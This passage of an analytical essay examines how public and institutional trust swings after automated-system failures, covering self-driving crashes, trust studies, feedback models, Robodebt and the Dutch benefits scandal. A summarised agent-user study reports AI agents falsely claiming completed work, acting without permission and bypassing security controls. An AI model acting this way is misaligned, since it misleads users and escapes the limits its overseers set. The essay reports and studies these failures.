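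An accident caused partly by complacency can also make the public distrust a machine. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car struck and killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The operator, whose job was to watch the road and take over, had relied on the car too much and was looking at a phone. US investigators listed Uber's failure to deal with operators' complacency among the contributing factors. After the crash, many people became more afraid of self-driving cars, even if they had never been in one.

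### Errors that somebody catches in time

Many errors cause no harm because a person or another system catches them. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, tested what such an error does to trust. They showed 157 people a simulated session in which a human adviser helped them choose university courses. In half the conditions, the adviser at first overlooked an invalid course. Depending on the condition, the adviser then found the mistake using a rule book, an AI tool found it when the adviser consulted the tool, or an AI tool flagged it automatically. Every participant ended up with a valid schedule.

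The mistake still damaged trust in the adviser. Without AI, the adviser's average trust rating was 85 out of 100 when there was no error and 64 when there was one. Participants were also less willing to use the adviser again, on a scale from 1 to 7:

| AI involvement | No error | Error, later corrected | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.36 | 4.39 | 1.97 |
| Adviser consults the AI | 6.10 | 4.89 | 1.21 |
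| AI monitors automatically | 5.93 | 5.32 | 0.61 |

The shrinking drop suggests that a visible safeguard reduces the loss of trust, but the differences between the three drops were not statistically significant. With only 22 to 29 people in each condition, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. Participants trusted the AI about equally whether or not it had caught a mistake. Kim and colleagues note that the AI was always right and never showed its reasoning, so participants had little basis for judging it.

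This experiment suggests that people's apparent bias against machines may partly be a bias in favour of themselves. In most of the 2015 experiments, the human forecaster was the participant. When the forecaster was somebody else, seeing the person's forecasts significantly lowered participants' confidence in that person, by about 0.3 points on a five-point scale. Confidence in the model fell by about 0.4 points.

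In this experiment, people penalised the adviser who had made the mistake and gave the safeguard no credit. That gives organisations a reason to keep near misses quiet rather than publicise them as evidence that their safeguards work. However, the participants were judging a course timetable and might react differently to a hospital or an airline.

### Would people delegate to an AI agent again?

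The most direct recent evidence on language models comes from people who already use AI agents, systems that carry out multi-step tasks on a user's behalf. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) identifies 23 types of failure from 163,487 Reddit posts, including agents claiming to have done work they never did, acting without permission and running for hours without progress. Seventy-three experienced users then rated five types each. For each one, they read a realistic scenario and said whether it had happened to them, how serious it was, how easy it would be to notice and how likely they would be to delegate again.

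People who had experienced a failure rated it 0.60 points less serious on a five-point scale than people who found the same failure plausible but had never experienced it. Their willingness to delegate again was also 0.87 points higher. Mittal and colleagues connect this to research on risk, which has found that people give a danger more weight when they have read about it than when they have learned about it from experience.

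One participant reported discarding all of an agent's changes and redoing the fix by hand, yet called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. Experienced users tended to rewrite their instructions or check more of the agent's work, while those only imagining a failure more often proposed restricting the agent's permissions. Both responses stop short of withdrawing the agent and resemble the milder steps an organisation can take.

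But this sample probably overstates people's tolerance. The researchers recruited experienced users, who rated their own frequency of use at 4.73 out of 5 on average. People who gave up on agents after a bad failure would be unlikely to take part. Participants who had experienced a type of failure may also have had only a mild case. Following new users from their first task would show how many leave after an error.

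Tolerance also depended on the type of failure. Participants were least willing to delegate again after an agent bypassed security controls (an average of 2.14 out of 5). They rated this the most serious type, followed by exposing private information. They also expected more serious types of failure to be less noticeable (a rank correlation of −0.61). Users may therefore adjust their trust mostly in response to small, obvious faults such as flattery, and miss the failures that would justify a rollback.

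Users also forget many of the failures they notice. Only 36 of the 73 participants described a specific delegation failure when asked for an example before seeing any scenarios. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, although 81% of those who later rated that failure said they had experienced it. A survey that asks users whether an agent has ever failed them could miss many failures unless it describes specific ones.

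### US drivers' fear of self-driving cars

Most people know about self-driving accidents from the news and have never ridden in a driverless car. The American Automobile Association (AAA) has surveyed US drivers about these cars for years, and its results are one of the few long records of public feeling before and after a well-known failure.

| AAA survey | Afraid to ride in a self-driving vehicle |
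|---|---|
| Early 2017 | 78% |
| December 2017 | 63% |
| April 2018 | 73% |
| Early 2019 | 71% |
| 2021 | 54% |
| 2022 | 55% |
| 2023 | 68% |
| 2024 | 66% |
| 2025 | 61% |

The ten-point rise in fear between December 2017 and April 2018 fits the idea that a visible failure damages trust. If each survey covered about 1,000 drivers, chance would rarely produce a difference of more than four points. Fear was almost as high a year later. But the Uber crash was not the only possible cause, because a Tesla driver using the company's driver-assistance system died in California the same month.

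Other changes in the series do not match single failures as well. Fear fell by 15 points during 2017, more than it rose after the Uber crash. It rose by 13 points between 2022 and 2023, before a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco in October 2023, and was two points lower in the first survey after that accident.

Changes in wording make the long-term trend uncertain. AAA's early reports refer to a "self-driving" car or vehicle, while those from the end of 2017 and from 2018 say "fully self-driving". A respondent might picture a steering wheel in the first but not in the second. Since 2021 AAA has also reported how many drivers are unsure. In 2025, 61% were afraid and 13% said they would trust the vehicle, leaving 26% in neither group. If earlier surveys pushed undecided people to pick a side, the change in the questionnaire caused some of the fall in reported fear between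 2019 and 2021.

Each survey also draws a new sample, so the series cannot show whether any individual changed their mind and then changed it back. The surveys measure fear, not use, and someone who tells a pollster they are afraid can still take a robotaxi when it is the cheapest ride available.

### What helps trust recover

Giving people some control over an imperfect model's forecasts has the best experimental support as a way to keep them using it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2018), 288 participants predicted students' test scores. They learned in advance that a statistical model's forecasts were off by 17.5 percentiles on average. When they had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own, 32% chose the model. When they could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 10 percentiles, 76% chose it.

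The amount of control hardly mattered. In a later experiment with 816 people, 47% chose a model that they could not adjust. The share rose to 71% when they could adjust it by up to 5 or 10 percentiles, and to 68% when the limit was 2.

Being able to adjust the model also changed how people reacted to poor results. In a fourth experiment, 818 participants made ten forecasts by an assigned method and then learned how far off they had been. Only those who had to use the model unchanged became significantly less satisfied and less confident. In the next round, 12% of them chose to rely on the model completely, compared with 30% of those who could adjust it.

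Participants who could change the forecasts freely were less accurate than those who could not change them, but more satisfied. Control made them less sensitive to evidence about performance, so it could keep people using a bad system as well as a good one. Tight limits on adjustment avoided most of the loss in accuracy. In the second round, people who chose small adjustments had an average error of 17.9 percentiles, about the same as those who used the model alone (18.2) and lower than those who relied on their own judgement (24.5).

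*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) repeated the adjustment experiment and again found that giving people control helped. Showing them how the model reached its predictions had no significant effect. Older evidence on explaining failures is more encouraging. In the 2003 experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, participants who learned why the aid might err kept more of their trust in it, but they also relied on it more when it did not deserve their trust.

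Evidence of improvement may work better. Berger and colleagues found that people no longer penalized a familiar algorithm for erring when it showed that it could learn from experience. This fits the earlier finding that people expect machines, unlike humans, to repeat their mistakes. Real improvement also gives users a better reason to return than an explanation does.

In *Three Strikes and You Are Out!* (2023), Esterwood and Robert had participants work with a robot that made repeated mistakes and then apologised, explained itself, promised to do better or denied responsibility. None of these responses fully restored trust. Apologies, explanations and promises worked about equally well, and denial consistently worked worst.

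Ordinary experience also seems to help, but the evidence is weaker. Kim and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Han and Ko in which later corrective interactions partly restored the trust lost after a serious error. The calmer agent users in Mittal's study fit this finding, although they may have been calmer partly because less calm users had already stopped using agents. Nearly all of the repair experiments lasted less than an hour and involved small stakes, so they provide little evidence about how long people stay away after a failure that injures someone.

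## Why would organisations and regulators swing, and do they?

An institution can go from too much trust to too little even if none of its members shares the algorithm aversion that psychologists find in experiments. Its officials answer to a public, work within fixed legal powers and often learn of a fault long after it began. A *swing* is a change that goes past the right level, as set by the cost test, so a strong response that the danger justified is not a swing. In a swing, a system that had too much freedom ends up with too little, and later perhaps with too much again.

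### Maor's over-reaction and under-reaction

The political scientist Moshe Maor has written about both errors in public policy. Maor (2012), in *Policy overreaction*, builds his account of over-reaction on overconfidence, because many people put too much faith in their intuitions. Maor (2014), in *Policy persistence, risk estimation and policy underreaction*, defines under-reaction as a response to rising risk that is systematically slow, insufficient or absent. To measure it, he subtracts costs from benefits twice, once for the actual policy and once for a timely and sufficient alternative. A policy is an under-reaction when

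net benefit of the actual policy − net benefit of the alternative < 0.

He then sorts under-reactions by whether officials judged the risk correctly and whether the main obstacle lay inside or outside their organisation.

| | Main obstacle inside | Main obstacle outside |
|---|---|---|
| Officials judge the risk correctly | *Directed*: small steps in the right direction | *Forced*: officials give way to outside constraints |
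| Officials underestimate the risk | *Symbolic*: declared support and superficial change | *No action* |

These types need different remedies. A safety team that knows a product is dangerous but can get only small fixes past its managers needs more authority. Better risk estimates would not help that team, though they might help a company that has not recognised the danger.

The formula does not distinguish doing too little from doing too much. Any policy worse than its alternative satisfies it, as Maor acknowledges in a footnote. An analyst must therefore name the alternative and say whether it is stricter or milder than what officials did.

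People also disagree about costs and benefits, and Maor counts perceived ones as well as objective ones. In *Strategic Policy Overreaction as a Risky Policy Investment* he accepts that over-reaction is both an objective fact and a matter of interpretation. On that view, a shutdown could become an over-reaction simply because the public came to resent it. Maor argues that it would be a mistake to wait for perfect measures before studying the subject. He suggests using cost-benefit analysis, opinion surveys and comparison with expert standards, such as the World Health Organization's recommendations on air quality. Few standards for what an AI agent may do are as settled as those recommendations.

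Meyer warns in *Theorising Over- and Under-Reaction in International Public Policy* that hindsight often distorts which cases scholars label as over-reaction or under-reaction. He adds that few studies test whether the two errors have common causes, though a theory of swings would need such tests.

Some apparent over-reactions are deliberate. Maor's *Understanding policy over- and underreactions in times of crisis* (2018) gives the example of central banks that lent freely during the 2007–08 financial crisis. The US Congress also allocated $700 billion to rescue the banking sector, then cut the sum to $475 billion once the economy stabilised. Maor calls this a doctrine of over-reaction, an "all or nothing" commitment to a goal whatever the cost.

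The example doesn't fit well with his own definition of an over-reaction as a policy that imposes costs without offsetting benefits. If the show of resolve stopped the panic, it may have been worth the money. Similarly, if a company withdraws an entire AI product to prove that it takes safety seriously, any trust it preserves is a benefit. Politicians can have worse motives for deliberately over-reacting, such as pandering to public opinion or wanting to appear informed.

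### Blame, memory, powers and delay

After an accident, journalists can identify the injured person and find out who allowed the system to run. The people who lose from a shutdown are harder to find. If a city suspends its robotaxis and a former passenger is then hurt in a crash with a human driver, few people will blame the suspension.

Suppose a pause would prevent 10 units of harm but sacrifice 20 units of benefit. The pause would do more harm than good, but an official who expects to be blamed for all of the harm and only a quarter of the lost benefit will compare 10 with 5 and order it.

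Before an accident, the same incentive favours leniency, because the harm is only a forecast while the users and investors who would object to a restriction can already complain. An official who responds to whichever loss is more visible will be too lenient before the accident and too strict after it.

Blame also discourages people from reporting failures. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) quotes the management scholar Amy Edmondson, who asked executives what share of their organisations' failures were truly blameworthy. The executives usually answered 2–5%, but said that their organisations treated 70–90% as blameworthy. These are impressions from conversations, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the gap is wide. Staff who expect blame may hide small failures until a large one exposes them.

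People judge how likely something is partly by how easily they can recall an example, which can lead them to overestimate or underestimate a danger. Psychologists call this the *availability heuristic*. In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described how it can reinforce itself. A vivid event makes people talk about a danger. The talk makes the danger easier to recall, so it seems more likely and people talk about it more. Some people join in because they take their neighbours' concern as evidence, while others keep their doubts quiet to protect their reputations. Officials may then face demands for far more action than the evidence supports. But Maor lists the same heuristic as a cause of under-reaction, since a danger with no memorable example is easy to dismiss.

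Some evidence suggests that publicity affects companies' decisions. According to *The Effects of the News Media on a Firm's Voluntary Product Recalls* (2022), news coverage affects voluntary recalls, but only those for severe faults, and has no such effect on involuntary recalls. This fits the idea that publicity influences managers where they have discretion. It does not show that the extra recalls were excessive, because some may have been overdue.

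An institution can also overcorrect for its last mistake. PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, published a piece quoting the political scientist Robert Jervis's suggestion that "those who remember the past are condemned to making the opposite mistakes". The piece applies this to the Cold War, when memories of Hitler and pre-war Japan may have made Americans too alarmed about the Soviet Union. Likewise, a regulator that was slow to act on one AI product might be too harsh on a second, even if the second product's maker had done nothing wrong.

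Regulators with limited powers can restrict a system too much or too little even when they judge its risk perfectly. If freedom is measured from 0 (banned) to 1 (unrestricted) and the right level is 0.6, a regulator who can only permit or forbid the system must give it either 0.4 too much freedom or 0.6 too little. California's DMV was close to having only those two options before its 2026 rules for driverless cars.

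Organisations can create a similar problem for themselves by recording lessons too broadly. Li and Zhao (2026), in *Why Organizational Rules Fail AI*, argue that companies often respond to an incident by adding another prohibition. In their example, a policy requires an AI system to empathise with upset customers before discussing a solution, which annoys a customer who only wants to know the refund amount. A rule against empathising would be too broad, and a better lesson is that the system should first find out what the customer needs.

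If a company keeps only the prohibitions, restrictions may accumulate with each incident, and nobody will know when it is safe to lift them. The rules would then keep tightening rather than swing back. Li and Zhao also warn that permanent records naming who was responsible for a failure can make staff less candid. Their paper is conceptual and does not measure how often these problems occur.

Finally, information arrives late because investigators need time to find a cause, and officials need more time to agree on a response. By then the company may have repaired the fault, so a restriction suited to the old system would apply to a safer one.

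### How delay turns a strong response into a swing

A small model illustrates the effect of delay. Its numbers are invented. Let *e(t)* be the gap in period *t* between the freedom that a regulator grants and the right level. A positive gap means too much freedom and a negative one too little. The regulator corrects the gap each period, but knows only what it was one period earlier:

e(t+1) = e(t) − g·e(t−1).

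The *gain*, *g*, is the strength of the response. With a gain of 0.8, the regulator corrects by 80% of the last known gap. The table starts with two periods in which the gap is 1. Its final column shows a regulator with the same gain but up-to-date information.

| Period | g = 0.2 | g = 0.8 | g = 1.2 | g = 0.8, no delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
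| 2 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.20 |
| 3 | 0.60 | −0.60 | −1.40 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 0.44 | −0.76 | −1.16 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.32 | −0.28 | 0.52 | 0.00 |
| 6 | 0.23 | 0.33 | 1.91 | 0.00 |

With a gain of 0.8, the regulator has almost reached the right level by period 2. But its latest information still shows the gap of 1 from period 1, so it cuts another 0.8 and overshoots. It then responds to the small excess from period 2 and tightens the rules again, although they are already too strict. It sees the overshoot only after that, and its correction eventually overshoots in the other direction.

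The solutions of the equation grow or shrink like powers of λ, where λ² − λ + g = 0, so

λ = (1 ± √(1 − 4g)) / 2.

For gains up to 0.25, both values of λ are real numbers between 0 and 1, and the gap closes smoothly. Above 0.25, the square root is of a negative number, so the gap oscillates. The swings then change in size by a factor of about √g each period, shrinking if the gain is below 1 and growing if it is above 1. At exactly 1, the same swing repeats every six periods. Without the delay, the regulator would overshoot only if the gain were above 1.

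A gentle response corrects the problem slowly. With a gain of 0.2, the system still has about a third of its excess freedom in period 5, and people may be getting hurt throughout. If too much freedom kills people and too little only inconveniences them, a strong response may be better even though it overshoots. Faster information would allow a strong response without the swing.

The model simplifies by assuming that the right level never changes, that the regulator can adjust freedom by any amount, and that nobody forgets. In *A Dynamic Model on Organizational Learning and Forgetting based on "Serious" Errors*, Liu and Triantis simulate a company that does forget. A serious error makes its managers pay more attention to safety almost at once, while their knowledge of how to prevent errors builds up slowly. As attention fades, the knowledge decays and the risk of another error rises. In one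 version, attention and knowledge rise and fall in shrinking cycles before settling. Liu and Triantis expect that in real companies new shocks would keep the cycle going.

The equations come from published theory and were not validated against real data. They produce the surprising result that a company focused on profit ends up with more safety knowledge than one focused on safety, because it makes more errors. This result follows from the assumption that safety knowledge comes from failure. A company that also learned from tests and other companies' accidents might avoid many of those errors and still know as much.

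Caution goes too far in the regulator model because the information is old, while in Liu and Triantis's simulation it fades because attention moves elsewhere. Either process would make caution rise and then fall, so that pattern alone is not evidence of overcorrection.

### Drug companies after a serious error

In *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting*, Haunschild, Polidoro and Chandler (2015) looked for this pattern in real companies. They developed their theory from the losses of the space shuttles Challenger and Columbia, then tested it on all the pharmaceutical firms that introduced drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) between 1997 and 2004.

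UT Austin News' *On Anniversary of Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes* (2016) reports that 48 of the 146 firms studied had a serious drug error. Such an error can lead a company to withdraw a drug, or the FDA to reject a new drug or add a boxed warning to a label. Afterwards, those firms applied for significantly fewer patents, the study's measure of innovation. They also tested drugs more and published more articles on new clinical trials, the study's measures of attention to safety. Both effects weakened over time.

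Polidoro adds in *Why Organizations Forget What They Learn From Failures* (2016, reposted by Fernando Fischmann) that the trials became larger as well as more numerous, and that the company also became more cautious with its other drugs.

That wider caution might be an overcorrection, because a fault in one drug is weak evidence against an unrelated one. It might also be sensible, if the error exposed poor testing throughout the company. Counts of patents and trials cannot show which it was, because they don't measure how many dangerous drugs the caution stopped or how many good ones it delayed.

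The later decline in caution can also be interpreted in more than one way. Polidoro calls it forgetting, which happens as employees leave, new executives arrive, public pressure eases and a quiet period creates false security. But some extra testing should end once it has answered the question that prompted it. Haunschild and colleagues argue that the activities that replace safety work lead to later errors, and if so, the decline does damage. Eight years is a short time to observe a drug company going through the whole cycle more than once.

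The shuttle cases fit the forgetting explanation better. NASA added safety staff and raised their status after Challenger exploded in 1986, but it gradually forgot these lessons as avoiding launch delays became more important. Columbia broke up in 2003. Polidoro also cites BP, whose Texas City refinery exploded in 2005, killing 15 people. Five years later, an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon rig killed 11. Courts ruling on the second disaster found that BP had continued to cut costs despite the safety risks.

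Both organisations are on Polidoro's list because they had a second disaster. An organisation that remembered its lessons would be much less likely to appear there, so these cases cannot show how common forgetting is. Both organisations also went back to under-reacting, with no clear sign that their earlier caution had been excessive.

The drug study is reasonable evidence that caution rises after a serious error and then fades. AI companies face the same competition between safety work and new products, so the pattern may well apply to them. The timing would probably differ, because a drug company can spend years testing a product, while an AI company can remove a restriction from a hosted model in minutes.

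### Rocket launches

Peter Madsen and Vinit Desai (2010) found longer-lasting learning in the space industry. According to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, they studied more than 4,600 orbital launches across nine countries between 1957 and 2004, including 426 failures. Organisations with past failures were less likely to fail on later launches than organisations with none. They estimated that after one year, organisations retained 89% of the knowledge from a failure but only 34% from a success. They inferred this from later launch results rather than testing what engineers knew.

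If these rates stayed constant, half of the knowledge from a failure would disappear in about six years, and half of the knowledge from a success in less than eight months. About 14% of the lessons from Challenger would remain 17 years later, when Columbia was lost. This is a rough extrapolation from an industry average to one organisation, but it shows how lessons could last for years, as the launch study suggests, and still fade before the next disaster.

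Madsen and Desai also found that organisations learn poorly from near misses. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts that insulation broke off during a flight of the shuttle Atlantis and damaged a booster rocket. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little about the problem. When insulation later broke off Columbia, the shuttle and its seven crew were lost. NASA then suspended flights, and investigators recommended 29 changes.

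Atlantis was what Kristina Dahlin and colleagues call a *spurious success*, a good outcome from a faulty process. Their review, which the Stockholm School of Economics describes in *How can individuals, groups and organizations learn from failure?* (2020), also covers *spurious failures*, which are bad outcomes from a correct process. An organisation that judges only by outcomes will respond too late to spurious successes and too strongly to spurious failures.

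The main launch result is open to a serious statistical objection. Madsen and Desai predicted whether a launch would fail from the organisation's total past successes and total past failures. Bennett and Snyder applied this type of analysis to random data in which every attempt had the same 1% chance of failure, so no learning was possible. The analysis still produced strong, statistically significant evidence of learning from failure.

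The attempts after an organisation's second failure, up to and including its third, are a run of successes that ends in a failure. The same is true between any two consecutive failures, so within each run the failure always comes when the total of past successes is highest. The regression therefore estimates that past successes make failure more likely and, to compensate, that past failures make it less likely. Anyone who trusted these estimates would conclude that organisations learn from failure and grow complacent after success, even if the data were randomly generated.

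Bennett and Snyder then studied liver transplants in the United States. With the usual method, centres appeared to learn from patients' deaths, but the effect was only about half as large as the one the method produced from random data. They also tried a method that avoids the problem by looking only at recent operations, and found little evidence of learning across 111,619 transplants. If a patient died within a day, the next patient at the same centre was 0.7 to 0.8 percentage points more likely to die within a day too, on a base of about 1.2%.

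They did not reanalyse the launch data, and they caution that their results do not disprove learning from failure. Madsen and Desai gave older launches less weight, which may reduce the problem. The 89% figure deserves little confidence until somebody repeats their study with a better method.

Even if the learning was real, it was not a swing towards too much caution. The study measured the chance that a launch would fail, so an organisation that became so cautious that it launched half as often could have improved on this measure while losing much of the benefit of its rockets.

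AI companies have far more attempts to learn from than rocket makers do, but their failures may be harder to recognise than a rocket explosion. For example, an AI agent can report work that it never did. The finding about near misses may therefore matter more for AI than the finding about disasters.

### Voluntary and mandated car recalls

Car recalls resemble AI rollbacks in that either the company or the regulator can start them. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) tested whether companies learn more from voluntary recalls or from ordered ones. One theory is that people analyse a problem more thoroughly when they have chosen to address it, and become defensive when ordered to. A rival theory is that a complacent company needs an external shock to learn.

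Haunschild and Rhee studied all recalls between 1966 and 1999 by carmakers that sold passenger cars in the United States, and measured learning as a fall in later involuntary recalls. Carmakers learned more from voluntary recalls than from mandated ones, which Haunschild and Rhee attribute at least partly to shallower learning after a mandated recall. The effect differed between generalist and specialist carmakers, so it may not apply equally to a company with one AI product and a company with dozens.

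Other explanations are possible. A carmaker that recalls its faulty cars early leaves fewer for the regulator to act on, so its involuntary recalls would fall even if its new cars were no better. Or careful companies may both volunteer more recalls and build safer cars. Bennett and Snyder do not list this study among their examples, but it follows the same learning-curve tradition, so it may have similar statistical problems. *Learning from Conformance Quality Failures That Triggered Product Recalls* describes the findings of earlier recall studies, including this one, as mixed.

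The result suggests learning, but it is not direct evidence of a swing or of forgetting. Later recall counts do not show whether a carmaker became too cautious, for example by delaying a useful safety feature.

If the result holds for AI, regulators have a reason to let a company propose its own rollback before they impose one. But the comparison with car recalls is weakest on disclosure. A carmaker has to tell owners about a recall and repair their cars, which leaves a public record. An AI company can change a hosted model without telling anyone, and a regulator who doesn't know about the change cannot check whether the company found the cause of the incident.

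## When do institutions keep a failing system too long?

A regulator can order a carmaker to recall its cars, but a government department that runs a faulty automated system may face no such order until somebody takes it to court. Departments in Australia and the Netherlands spent years wrongly accusing benefit claimants, and both governments are still paying compensation.

### Robodebt's false debts

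The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry that Australia set up in 2022, traced Robodebt to a 2015 budget measure. The measure was meant to recover benefits overpaid as far back as the 2010–11 financial year, and it relied heavily on a calculation called *income averaging*.

Each fortnightly Australian benefit payment depends on what the recipient earned in that fortnight. Robodebt took a person's income over a longer period, such as a tax year, and averaged it across the fortnights. Suppose a student claims benefits for half the year while earning nothing, then works for the other half and earns A$2,000 a fortnight. She earns A$26,000 over the year, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100, she appears to have been overpaid by A$450 in each of her 13 fortnights on benefits. She gets a demand for A$5,850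 although she owes nothing.

Averaging works for people whose income is steady all year, but many people claim benefits because theirs is not. The student might need payslips from several years ago to disprove the debt.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2014 | The Department of Human Services outlines the scheme in a minute that mentions no legal obstacle |
| November 2014 | A second department, Social Services, receives legal advice that averaging "did not accord with legislation" |
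| 2015 | The government includes the scheme in its budget and starts a pilot |
| 2015–2019 | Tribunals repeatedly reject averaging and oversight agencies hold inquiries, but the scheme continues |
| 2019 | The scheme ends, and the Federal Court finds it unlawful |
| 2020 | The government settles a class action and cuts averaged debts to zero, and the prime minister apologises |
| July 2023 | The Royal Commission publishes its report |
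| June 2026 | A judge approves further compensation |

The 2014 advice had little effect partly because the wrong department held it. LSJ, an Australian legal magazine, reports that the Commission found no evidence that Social Services passed it to Human Services at the time.

Later warnings came one case at a time. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* mentions numerous tribunal decisions against averaging. Such a decision could cancel one person's debt, but the department could still calculate the next person's debt the same way.

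The promised savings also made Robodebt hard to end. Ending it would have left a gap in the budget, and payments on false debts looked like money recovered, so the scheme's errors made it appear to work. Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023) reprints the preface by the commissioner, Catherine Holmes, who was struck by how far public servants would go to help ministers "on a quest for savings". She also found dishonesty and collusion to hide the scheme's lack of a legal basis.

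barnoldlaw's *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023) notes that the Royal Commission's report also criticised two watchdogs, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's office and the Information Commissioner's office. In its response, the Australian Government conceded that checks and balances should have ended Robodebt long before the court ruled. It accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

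The department clearly under-reacted to Robodebt's failures. It could have kept comparing tax and benefit records to find possible overpayments, while demanding money only when it had evidence of fortnightly earnings. That restriction would have prevented most of the false debts and still let the department recover genuine ones. The case for it was strong before the scheme began and grew stronger with each tribunal decision.

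SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. Two class action settlements, of A$112 million and A$548.5 million, account for about A$660 million of that total. Refunded and cancelled debts probably make up most of the rest. The second settlement includes A$475 million for about 125,000 people, an average of A$3,800 each. In September 2026 the government was preparing a law to exempt these payments from tax and from the income tests for benefits, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

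The 2020 decision also covered debts based only partly on averaging, according to a summary of the Commission's report by APRA (2024), Australia's financial regulator. The government therefore probably cancelled some debts for genuine overpayments. To identify these, it would have had to ask the same people for the same old payslips again, so the broad rule was reasonable.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

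According to Amnesty International, the Dutch tax authority's risk-scoring model for childcare benefits learned from experience without meaningful human oversight and flagged non-Dutch nationals more often than Dutch nationals.

In a simplified example of such a loop, two groups of 1,000 parents each make mistakes at the same rate, 5%. Officials check 400 files from the first group and 100 from the second, and find 20 mistakes in the first and 5 in the second. A model that learns from these totals will rate the first group as four times as risky and send officials even more of that group's files. Officials will find mistakes in those files and conclude that the model works.

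The authority stopped parents' benefits and demanded large repayments. Some families lost their homes, and some parents lost custody of their children. The parliamentary inquiry counted about 26,000 affected families. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) gives a figure of nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants.

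These parents had little political influence, and each faced the authority alone. The accusation probably made them harder to believe, since an official who thinks a parent is a fraudster will expect a denial. The wrongful accusations became public in 2018, but the cabinet did not resign over them until 2021.

Compensation is still incomplete. About 69,500 parents had applied by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to Officiële bekendmakingen, the Dutch government's publications site. In a March 2026 letter republished on the parliamentary papers site 1848.nl, the government said officials had finished the main assessment for every parent. Many parents are now claiming for additional losses, four in five of them through a foundation called SGH. SGH closes about 300 cases a month but would need to close at least 675 to meet the government's target of making every offer by the end of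 2027, according to Dagblad010's *Vertraging dreigt bij toeslagenherstel, Palmen grijpt weer in* (2026).

The state's costs may grow further. On 25 November 2026, a court in The Hague published a ruling that the state is liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

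### Did the Netherlands then go too far?

The government may have compensated too many people. It first expected several thousand victims but paid 44,000 people, according to NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). The article summarises an investigation by the newspaper NRC, which interviewed seven people close to the process and read internal emails and memos. These sources indicated that at least 20,000 of the 44,000 were not victims. At €30,000 or more each, their compensation would total at least €600 million.

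The disputed payments went to parents whose benefits the authority had apparently stopped without first sending a letter. The government treated the missing letter as proof of bias, because without one the parents had no chance to respond. But officials warned from the start that many of these parents had received letters. In 2026 government auditors confirmed that records of those letters existed and were accurate. NRC's sources said the responsible ministers knew of the records but blocked their use because they feared seeming to mistreat the parents again.

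The ministry did not explicitly deny this. It replied that counting the wrong payments would require reassessing every file, and that officials had widely assumed the records were incomplete. It will not ask for the money back. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), the overly broad scheme also delayed help for real victims.

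Officials can weigh compensation the same way they weigh a rollback. Refusing a real victim repeats the original injustice, so a generous rule made sense while officials believed the records were unreliable. The rule became harder to defend once colleagues had told them otherwise, because they could have checked the letters in a few hundred files. If NRC's sources are right, ministers ignored internal warnings during the repair, much as Australian officials did during Robodebt.

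Dutch enforcement may also have overcorrected. *Misbruik en oneigenlijk gebruik op het gebied van belastingen* (2026), a letter to parliament from the Dutch social affairs ministry (Ministerie van Sociale Zaken en Werkgelegenheid), compares enforcement to a pendulum, becoming very mild after one incident and very strict after another. It cites signs that enforcement is now too mild, with officials in a considerable number of municipalities imposing no fines or other penalties because they are afraid of making a mistake.

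The letter is unusually direct evidence of a swing because the government is describing its own conduct. But it gives no figures for the lost fines and does not say which incident made officials afraid. It is also only indirect evidence about how governments treat algorithms, because it concerns penalties that people impose.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam began designing an algorithm called Smart Check in 2019 and tried to avoid the faults of earlier Dutch systems. The model screened new welfare applications and selected some for investigation, a job caseworkers had done until then. The city wanted to run fewer investigations and find real errors in a larger share of them. It projected savings of €2.4 million a year and up to 125 fewer people facing debt collection.

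The model calculated a risk score from 15 facts about an applicant, such as assets, earlier benefits and number of addresses. It left out nationality, gender and age. Applications that scored above 0.56 went to an investigator, and people made every later decision. The city trained the model on 3,400 past investigations, which could contain the investigators' biases.

Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* analyses the results. Lighthouse, an investigative newsroom, designed tests that the city ran on its confidential data. These are the figures for the first version of the model:

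| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants the model flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of applicants who did not warrant investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

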